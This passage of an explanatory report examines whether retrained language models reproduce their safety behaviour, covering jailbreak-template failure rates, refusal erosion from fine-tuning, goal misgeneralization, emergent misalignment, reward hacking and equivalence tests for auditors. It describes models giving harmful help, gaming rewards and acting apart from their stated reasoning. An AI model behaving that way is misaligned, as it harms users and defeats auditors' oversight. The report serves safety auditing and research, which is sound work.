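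By contrast, repeating only the post-training reproduced the models' failures as closely as the test could measure. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models again from the same pretrained checkpoints, with the same post-training seeds. The new models' failures had a corrected correlation of 0.9999 with those of the old models, although the weights were not identical. A developer who keeps the pretrained checkpoint therefore avoids the largest source of variation in this experiment.

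### How often a model fails, and where

The average non-refusal rate was much easier to reproduce than the pattern of failures. Across twelve models from three pretraining runs on one data recipe, the average ranged from 46% to 51% by the judge's scores, and from 27% to 30% after correcting for the judge's errors.

Retraining also reproduced general ability. The three original models from that recipe averaged 57.9% on ten standard tests, and the two same-seed reruns averaged 58.1% and 57.8%. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), same-seed reruns of several small language models ended within 0.0029 of the original loss. An engineer who looked only at such averages would conclude that the retraining had worked.

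The averages do still vary. Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in average non-refusal rate, across all 150 models, came from each source:

- 49% came from the data recipe.
- 32% came from the pretraining run within a recipe.
- 19% came from the post-training seed.

The 95% confidence intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data recipe, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run), so the exact split is uncertain. But the data recipe clearly matters more for how often a model fails than for which requests it fails on.

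This variation makes it hard to tell which pretraining data produces a safer model. A single model's average typically lies about 3.4 points from the long-run average for its data recipe, and the recipes differ by about the same amount. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, the result was the reverse of the ranking from the full set of models in 23.4% of cases. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the typical error to about 2 points.

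Models differ more in which prompts they fail on. The team looked at prompts on which a model failed to refuse at least nine times out of ten. A second model from the same pretraining run also failed to do so on 75% of these prompts, compared with 61% for a model from a new run on the same data and 59% for one from a run on different data.

The strongest attack also often changed when pretraining was repeated. The most effective of the 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Each template appears in just 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes are between templates that work about equally well. But even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model from a new run, compared with 2% of the time on a model from the same run. A developer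 who hardened a retrained model against the attack that worked best on the old model might well have missed the one that worked best on the new model.

A model's failures are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The team took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the most similar model in a set of 75 others, one per run. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time on average when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same approach identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 attempts, compared with about two expected from guessing. The matched models differed only in the order of their post-training examples, so heavier fine-tuning might erase this pattern.

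Separate runs may nevertheless refuse by a similar internal mechanism. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in them, the refusal direction, that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. When Chang and colleagues removed this pattern from twelve models, all of them refused far less often. A pattern from one pretraining run had almost no effect on a model from another run when used unchanged. After the team rotated it to line up with that model's activations, it had on average about 90% of the effect of the model's own pattern. For one of the three pretraining runs, the rotation seems to have depended on chat formatting that every prompt shares, so this is weaker evidence than the correlations.

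### How far the result can be trusted

With a correlation of 0.81, the models still have a lot in common. A straight-line prediction from one model's rates would account for about two-thirds of the variance in the other's (0.81² ≈ 0.66). The team also took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most and tested them on a model from a new run of the same recipe, which failed about 93% as often. Most attacks that are very effective on the old model will therefore still work on the new one, so an old list of failures is a good place to start testing.

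However, much of this agreement would exist even if nobody had tried to reproduce the model. Some disguises work on almost every model, and some requests are easy for almost every model to recognise, which helps explain why even models with different data recipes correlate at 0.779. When the team subtracted the average effect of each template and each request for the prompts built from templates, the gap between shared and separate pretraining runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Separate runs differ mainly in how the model responds to a particular request in a particular disguise.

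Models agreed more on undisguised harmful requests, with correlations of 0.890 between models from different pretraining seeds and 0.899 between same-seed reruns. Retraining should therefore reproduce refusals of ordinary harmful requests better than the headline figures suggest. On harmless prompts, the same-seed reruns agreed less with the original and each other (0.819) than models with different seeds did (0.851), so the small benefit of reusing the seed may not extend to every kind of prompt.

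The judge, WildGuard, is the weakest part of the measurement. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% across the 150 models, but an audit against human labels lowered this to 27.8%. WildGuard identified nearly all the real non-refusals, but human labellers disagreed with almost half of its non-refusal labels. Such errors could exaggerate the main result, because two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical responses, and the judge would make the same mistake on both.

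To check this, two members of the team labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Models from a shared run still agreed more than models from separate runs. The difference in raw correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.203 when the judge labelled the same responses. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain. The two labellers also disagreed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

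The same-seed result comes from one original model and two reruns, all trained with the same data recipe. Its 95% interval, 0.835 to 0.853, accounts for variation across prompts but not across pretraining runs, so a different original model could give a figure outside it. Repeating this part of the study with more seeds would be simple but expensive.

The study is a preprint, and other researchers have not yet replicated it, but the team wrote down many of its predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed. In one trial, they rebuilt a 150-million-weight model and expected its prediction error to stay within 1% of the original's on every set of test text, but the largest difference was 4.7%. They then trained the same model again for part of the run, and their two attempts differed by at least as much. This suggested that the 1% limit was too strict to allow for ordinary variation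 between runs with the same seed.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the post-training that large developers use. Swapping in different public safety data barely changed the gap between shared and separate runs, at 0.178 versus 0.175. But the models had no reinforcement learning and failed far more often than a developer would accept in a commercial product. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request has few failures to compare, and more intensive safety training might remove the differences between pretraining runs or leave a small set of failures that varies from run to run.

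### Do larger models converge?

The problem would shrink as models grew if larger models learned nearly the same thing from the same data regardless of seed. Chang and colleagues tested models of three sizes on one data recipe. The correlation between models with different pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. It was highest for the largest models but did not rise steadily with size, and each size had only three pretraining runs.

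*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of seeds for smaller models, with 50 pretraining runs split evenly across five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62.5%. The refusal tests also showed stable averages and different individual answers, although the PolyPythias models had no safety training.

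Agreement (kappa) peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around the 1,000th update, then fell to about 0.5 by the 10,000th and stayed there. Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest model size, had unusual accuracy. Their loss had spiked during training, so a developer would probably have noticed a problem. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect that the tests were unreliable and that the models' biases didn't really differ so much.

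The best evidence for convergence comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used five seeds at each of the same five sizes and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next word. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities, p and p′:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)],

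where the sum covers every possible next word w. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If one model starts its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Dear" 10% of the time, and another does so 75% and 25% of the time, the divergence is about 0.07 with natural logarithms. If the second model is at 50% and 50%, it rises to about 0.37.

The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use the surrounding text, even though every model was getting better at prediction. After about 2,000 updates they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended training about as different as they had started.

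This supports the idea that size helps, but the models had at most 410 million weights, and they converged much less on some kinds of text than on others. Models trained from different seeds became fairly consistent on common words and grammatical words such as "the". They varied more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. Disguised harmful requests are also unusual text, so average convergence could hide differences on the prompts that matter for safety. Fehlauer and colleagues did not test refusals, so this remains a guess.

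Evidence from models with several billion weights is mostly limited to average scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models, each with seven billion weights, on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order. Only their starting weights differed. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, the models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across models. Scores varied more on small tests, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100 questions.

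Models with such stable scores could still have given different answers. Suppose each new model's result on 1,800 of the HellaSwag questions was effectively a coin flip, while all the models agreed on the rest. The coin flips would mostly cancel out in the total scores, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, the figure Madaan and colleagues found. Yet any two models would differ on about 900 questions, or 9% of the test. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the study reports how much total scores varied, not how often pairs of models agreed.

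Even average scores are not always so steady. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), 1.3-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens had very different benchmark scores across eight seeds, and substantial differences remained when only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable, which suggests that the two studies disagree partly because they used different tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows how an average over several tests can hide variation in individual tests. Three runs continued training a 1.6-billion-weight model from a checkpoint 90% of the way through, each using different data for the last 10%. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, while scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%.

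No developer appears to have published a repeated pretraining run at frontier scale. The largest models that researchers report training repeatedly with only the seed changed seem to be the ten from Madaan and colleagues. Each took about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang and colleagues. The models are not public, so outsiders cannot give them safety training and compare their refusals. Repeated runs are scarce even at smaller sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models of up to 3.1 billion weights, but notes that this is uncommon and that comparable studies of models with up to eight billion weights ran each method once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained its most important three-billion-weight models with three seeds and the others only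 once because of the cost.

A large developer could get partial evidence more cheaply by repeating only the end of pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro with branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens. The branches' refusals were similar after fine-tuning on example conversations, but differed after the rest of post-training, which was the same for every branch. Because the branches saw different text at the end of pretraining, the experiment did not show whether chance alone would make refusals differ. A developer could test this by training several copies from a late checkpoint on the same remaining data in different orders, then giving each copy the same safety training. If the copies failed on different prompts, that would be strong evidence that a complete rerun would also change which prompts the model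 fails on. If they all failed on the same prompts, the developer would still not know how much variation the earlier part of pretraining could cause.

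## Does repeating fine-tuning or reinforcement learning change safety behaviour?

When a developer keeps the pretrained checkpoint and repeats only the post-training, the new model usually refuses about as often as the old one. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the failures of models that shared a pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, even when their post-training seeds differed. But the tests measured refusals, which those models had learned from example conversations. Behaviour that the training examples do not directly teach seems to vary more from run to run, although most of the evidence about language models comes from experiments with only two to five runs of each kind.

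### Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless examples

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals even if the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two public question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that contained no safety-related questions. Each run made five passes through its data, and the team saved a checkpoint after each one. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

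The team then sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of risk. A language model judged whether each response gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the fraction of requests that got such help. Fine-tuning on the original answers raised this score substantially for both models and both datasets, so the direction of the effect was repeatable, but its size was less repeatable. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

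Retraining caused only part of that difference. The team generated these responses at temperature 0.7, so even a single checkpoint can score differently on two attempts. With 440 requests, sampling adds a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, which would spread five scores over less than 5 points on average. But the nine-point range is the widest of many that the team measured, and the widest range would be larger than average even if the seed had no effect. Nine points is therefore closer to an upper limit for these models than to a typical result. Scores still varied between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling adds no noise.

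Training on the model's own answers did much less damage, so the content of the examples matters as well as the seed. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, and its harmfulness score went down. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after fine-tuning. An outsider who repeats a run through such a service can see only part of the procedure, and the company could change it between runs.

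The published scores are totals, so they do not show whether models with different seeds helped with the same requests.

### Checkpoints that match until the next stage

Post-training usually has several stages, and an auditor may see a model before the last stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which Chang and colleagues cite, tested whether models that behave alike at one stage respond alike to the next. Lu and colleagues made six branches from a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or text about safety. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

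Every branch then received the same supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, including some refusals. Next came preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal this last stage removed:

E = R(after supervised fine-tuning) − R(after the next stage),

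where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. They also tried replacing preference training with reinforcement learning on two kinds of arithmetic problem, where only a correct answer earned a reward. The table gives the loss in percentage points for two of the branches, with the standard deviation across three post-training seeds.

| Stage after supervised fine-tuning | Branch with web text last | Branch with safety text last |
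|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 ± 0.8 | 24.0 ± 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 ± 2.8 | 6.1 ± 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 ± 1.6 | 10.5 ± 2.4 |

Before preference training, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. Afterwards they refused about 57% and 64%. The two branches had also scored about the same on general ability and instruction following, and they learned the arithmetic equally well, so none of the usual measurements indicated that the web branch would lose more of its refusals.

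Suppose an auditor tests a new model after supervised fine-tuning and finds that it refuses 89.5% of harmful requests. The developer's previous model had almost the same score at that point and then lost 24 points in preference training, so the auditor forecasts a final rate of about 65%. If the new model responds as the web branch did, it will actually refuse about 57%. Repeating the intermediate test with more prompts would not correct the forecast. The auditor has to test the model after the last stage, because a training stage may affect two checkpoints differently even when their test scores match. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was last trained on along with its scores.

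The order of the training data also mattered. Two branches trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. On one set of prompts, the refusal rate fell by 25.2 points in the branch that trained on the safety text last and by 44.2 points in the branch that trained on it first. The safety-last branch also refused more harmless requests than the other branch, so what it kept was partly a general tendency to refuse.

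The branches differed in their training data, not their seeds. The effect may also matter less for models with longer pretraining. The safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points in the original experiment, 3.0 points (standard deviation 4.5) when the team made the branches after 504 billion tokens, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. This is likely because the 500 million added tokens were about 1% of the earlier training in the original experiment but only about 0.01% at 4 trillion. Adding only 5 million tokens at the original starting point, also about 0.01%, had almost no effect.

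The standard deviations in the table are more direct evidence about repeating post-training. Three runs of preference training from a fixed checkpoint reduced refusal by almost the same amount each time. Results varied more with reinforcement learning, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but the results are consistent with reinforcement learning being harder to repeat.

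### Examples that fit more than one rule

A training task is underspecified if several rules fit the training examples equally well but give different answers on other inputs. Suppose that all the fraudulent emails in a model's safety training pretend to come from banks. The model could learn to refuse requests for fraud, or it could learn to refuse requests for emails that mention banks. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, but a model that learned the second would still write a fraudulent email from a fake delivery company. Chance differences in training, such as random starting weights, may determine which rule the model learns.

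The clearest demonstration comes from small programs that learn to move through mazes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent (a program that chooses actions) that was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It usually chose the gem, and runs with other random seeds gave the same result, which suggested a stable preference for colour.

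Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze, which cut training time from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes per agent and let them train more than 1,000 agents. They tested the first 100, which differed only in their random seeds, in 1,000 mazes each. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents went for the line and others went for the gem, and most of them still moved through the maze efficiently. A test with only yellow lines would not have revealed this difference, because all the agents were good at finding yellow lines.

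Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the agents' choices by which colour channel each agent relies on, rather than by colour or shape as people see them. An agent receives each image as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by detecting either one. An agent that relies on red can barely detect a green line, so it heads for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the green line had learned to rely on green. In mazes with a plain black background, an agent's choice between a red line and a green line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line. That supports their explanation but leaves room for other causes.

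They also trained 512 agents to find a white line and looked for unusual behaviour. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. A study with five seeds would have had about a 1% chance of including that agent. The seed in these experiments also selected the training mazes, so part of the variation could come from different training data. A language-model developer who reuses the same dataset would not have that source of variation.

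These agents are tiny compared with language models, and their confusion about colours has no obvious counterpart in text. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier research on several kinds of model, in which retraining with a new seed left test scores unchanged but altered performance on unfamiliar inputs. They also cite similar results for gender bias in language models. They expect large models to have the same problem but note that nobody could afford to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to find out.

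Later maze experiments focus more on the training procedure than on the seed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared 108 agents, most of which had learned to reach one object in a first stage of training and another in a second. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and swapping the stages could change an agent's final preferences. In these mazes, shape influenced the agents more than colour did. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so the general patterns are better supported than the preferences of any one agent.

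A better training procedure may also make the result depend less on chance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on randomly generated environments with methods that focus on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Ordinary training produced agents with unintended goals, and the alternative methods were less prone to this. The equivalent for a language model would be to add training examples where the competing rules lead to different behaviour, such as the fake delivery company, but this works only if the developer has thought of the rules.

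### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. One can see this as a case of underspecification, because the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and the broader rule "do harm".

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 openly available models. They fine-tuned each one on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. A language model scored the answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best behaviour. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model, for every model with at least one statistically significant result (marked †).

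| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06† | 4.42† |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02† | 1.21† |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29† |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00† |

With seed 100, two of the 12 models showed significant emergent misalignment. With seed 200, five did. Counting significant results can exaggerate the disagreement between seeds, because effects of almost the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. For example, Llama's effect of 0.99 was not significant, while Qwen3-30B-Base's effect of 1.00 was. But Llama's effect also doubled between seeds, although some of that may be ordinary variation in its answers. Two runs per model are enough to show that a single run can mislead, but not to measure how widely the results vary.

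The seed also affected when the problem appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early, after the model has learned the task but before its other behaviour deteriorates. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who found the safe stopping point in one run and reused it in the next could stop too late.

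Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice gave more uniform results, with all 12 models showing significant misalignment. The test questions were about harm and safety, which are closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code. This suggests that a model's behaviour is more predictable on topics closer to its fine-tuning examples.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less evidence of variation between runs. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. If luck or small changes in procedure decided whether the model became broadly harmful, some runs should have learned the financial advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. The researchers found no clear example of this, and the differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers. The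 study did not test different seeds and used only one model and one dataset, but it gives reason to suspect that some reported differences between runs are measurement noise.

Small changes to the data may matter more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers removed an incidental difference between the sets of examples without changing their meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A developer who reformats the same examples before retraining might therefore get a different result for reasons unrelated to the seed.

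Like an average refusal rate, an overall misalignment rate can hide differences in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often showed very different mixes of these behaviours. The study compared different models and datasets, so whether repeating one procedure with only the seed changed can produce such differences remains to be tested.

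### Variation in reinforcement learning

Repeated reinforcement learning can produce stable scores. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training models to write programs, with three seeds for each of three versions of the training data. The proportion of problems solved had a standard deviation of at most about half a percentage point in models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points in models with 7 billion. The type of failure varied more. In the larger models, the proportion of programs that exceeded their resource limits had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, although the ranking of the data versions was the same for every seed.

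The experiments in *Why2Speak* (2026) produced much less consistent results on a question closer to safety. They measured how far a model's actions depend on its written reasoning, which matters to auditors who read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Three runs with a reward for accuracy scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. Three runs with a reward for faithful reasoning scored between 0.063 and 0.110. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards. Every result was statistically significant when tested within its own run, so an auditor with only one model could not have known that another run could reverse the finding.

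Many results about reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend, may have the same weakness. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a method for preventing reward hacking in a small simulated environment, relies mostly on single runs and warns that results can change even with the seed fixed. Its new experiments found no reward hacking under one version of the method, but they used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The agents may have learned too little to exploit their reward.

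### Is post-training repeatable?

There is a good case that a shared pretrained checkpoint makes post-training fairly repeatable. Chang and colleagues' models failed on nearly the same prompts across post-training seeds, preference training reduced refusals by almost the same amount in each of Lu and colleagues' runs, and coding scores barely changed. The starting weights contain most of what the model knows, and post-training changes them comparatively little. On this view, the less stable results come mainly from small tests, loosely controlled data or weak training.

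The opposing argument is that refusals are unusually easy to reproduce, because safety training includes thousands of examples of them and a test averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Developers may have far fewer examples of the right behaviour in long tasks where a model uses tools and makes its own plans. Small differences can also accumulate there. Suppose one training run produces a model with a 1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, and another produces a model with a 2% chance. A test with one question per conversation would hardly distinguish the two models, but if the steps are independent, they will break the rule at least once in 39% and 64% of 50-step tasks, respectively.

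Both arguments may be right about different behaviours. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek and compared three seeds. The reasoning was entirely in Greek every time, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the training recipes they compared. A developer who had checked only the language would have missed this variation.

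An auditor should thus be more willing to apply an old result to a repeated post-training run if the result concerns ordinary refusals than if it concerns unfamiliar situations or long tasks. Measuring the variation directly would take more runs than researchers usually report. The Greek study estimates that detecting its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, would require about 11 seeds for each recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. A large developer could do that many short fine-tuning runs, but probably couldn't repeat the reinforcement learning behind a frontier model that many times.

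## How can an auditor test whether two models behave alike?

An auditor who compares a retrained model with the original will almost always find some gap between their scores, and has to decide whether it is small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test measures the evidence for a difference, which may be weak only because the auditor ran too few trials, so a non-significant result does not show that the models behave alike. An equivalence test can show that any difference is smaller than a stated margin, but a narrow margin requires thousands of trials. The result applies only to the measure and the kinds of prompt that the auditor chose.

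### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one completed it in 6 of 10.

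Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for these results. If the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The checkpoints could still differ in capability. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to about 60 points in favour of the newer one. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per checkpoint would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. AISI described the newer checkpoint's results as stronger, and it also had evidence from a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed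 it.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no important difference is widespread in the life sciences. Such a result can also mean that the data are too few or too variable to reveal a difference. The mistake creates a bad incentive for developers who want to show that a retrained model is as safe as the old one, because smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference.

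### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the models differ by an important amount and accepts that they are equivalent only if the data rule this out. The standard version, called two one-sided tests or TOST, has four steps:

1. Choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the results.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new model's failure rate is higher than the old model's by Δ or more.
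3. Test the hypothesis that it is lower by Δ or more.
4. Accept equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses, usually at the 5% level.

An auditor can reach the same decision by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error. The table shows possible results for a margin of 1 percentage point. A positive difference means the new model fails more often.

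| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.4 to +0.6 | The models are equivalent within the margin |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | The new model is worse, but by less than the margin |
| −2.0 to +3.0 | The data are inconclusive |
| +1.5 to +3.0 | The new model is worse by more than the margin |

A test can detect a difference between two sets of scores even when the difference is small enough for the scores to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports this result in language models. It set a margin of 10 points for the difference between a model's scores in the two languages. For four models, an ordinary test detected differences of up to 4.8 points, but an equivalence test placed all four within the margin.

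### Choosing the margin

A margin of 10 percentage points may suit puzzles, but it would be far too wide for most safety tests. If the old model fails on 5% of harmful requests, a new model could fail on 14%, almost three times as often, and still be within the margin. Even a margin of 1 point is wide when failures are rare. If the old model fails on 0.1% of requests, a new one could fail about ten times as often and still pass.

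An auditor can avoid this by setting the margin as a ratio. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug regulation, where the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between two drugs' average measurements must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Applied to a failure rate of 5%, those limits would allow a new rate between 4% and 6.25%. An auditor could also choose the margin based on how much harm it would allow. With a million harmful requests a year, a rise of 1 percentage point in the failure rate means 10,000 more failures, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

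No statistical formula can decide how large a difference matters, but the auditor can state the chosen margin openly. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it before the test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Choosing the margin after the test weakens the claim that the models behave alike. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated the narrowest margin that its data would support, and explains that such a figure only rules out larger effects, so smaller ones could still matter.

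Developers often don't state a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

### How many trials the test needs

Suppose that two models have true failure rates p_A and p_B, and the auditor tests each one n times. If the rates are equal, the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of passing the test is approximately

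n = [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ².

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error in each test. The figure 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing to confirm a true equivalence, which the two tests share equally. With both rates at 5% and a margin of 1 point,

n = (0.0475 + 0.0475) × 8.57 / 0.0001 ≈ 8,100.

Each model therefore needs about 8,100 independent trials. Because the formula divides by Δ², halving the margin requires four times as many trials. *Safety and validity of extracorporeal fenestration and in situ fenestration*, the protocol for a trial of two surgical techniques, used a formula of the same form. With a margin of 10 percentage points and event rates of 3.8%, it needed only 77 patients in each group. The table gives other cases for language models.

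| Situation | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| Both rates 5%, margin 2 points | 2,000 |
| Both rates 5%, margin 1 point | 8,100 |
| Both rates 5%, margin 0.5 points | 33,000 |
| Rates of 5% and 5.5%, margin 1 point | 25,000 |
| Both rates 45%, margin 10 points | 420 |

The fourth row shows that equivalence is harder to establish when the models do differ slightly, because the interval has to fit between the true difference and the margin. The last row roughly matches AISI's comparison. An auditor would need about 420 attempts with each of the two Mythos checkpoints to show that they were within 10 points of each other on "The Last Ones", and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

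Sending both models the same prompts can reduce the number of trials. The variance term in the formula is then the disagreement rate, which is the share of prompts on which only one model fails. If each model fails on 5% of prompts and they share half of their failures, they disagree on 5%, and the auditor needs about 4,300 prompts instead of 8,100. If they share no failures, they disagree on 10%, and the number of prompts needed does not fall.

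Singh used this approach to compare two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their average scores were 0.58 points apart, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems. He calculated that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. His formula uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which leaves out one of the two ways to fail the test. Testing 2,730 problems would therefore give the auditor roughly a 60% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would take about 3,800.

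If an auditor cares only about whether the new model is worse, one of the two tests is enough, and the example with 5% failure rates needs about 5,900 trials instead of 8,100. But a model that refused everything would pass that test, so the auditor would also have to check its answers to harmless requests.

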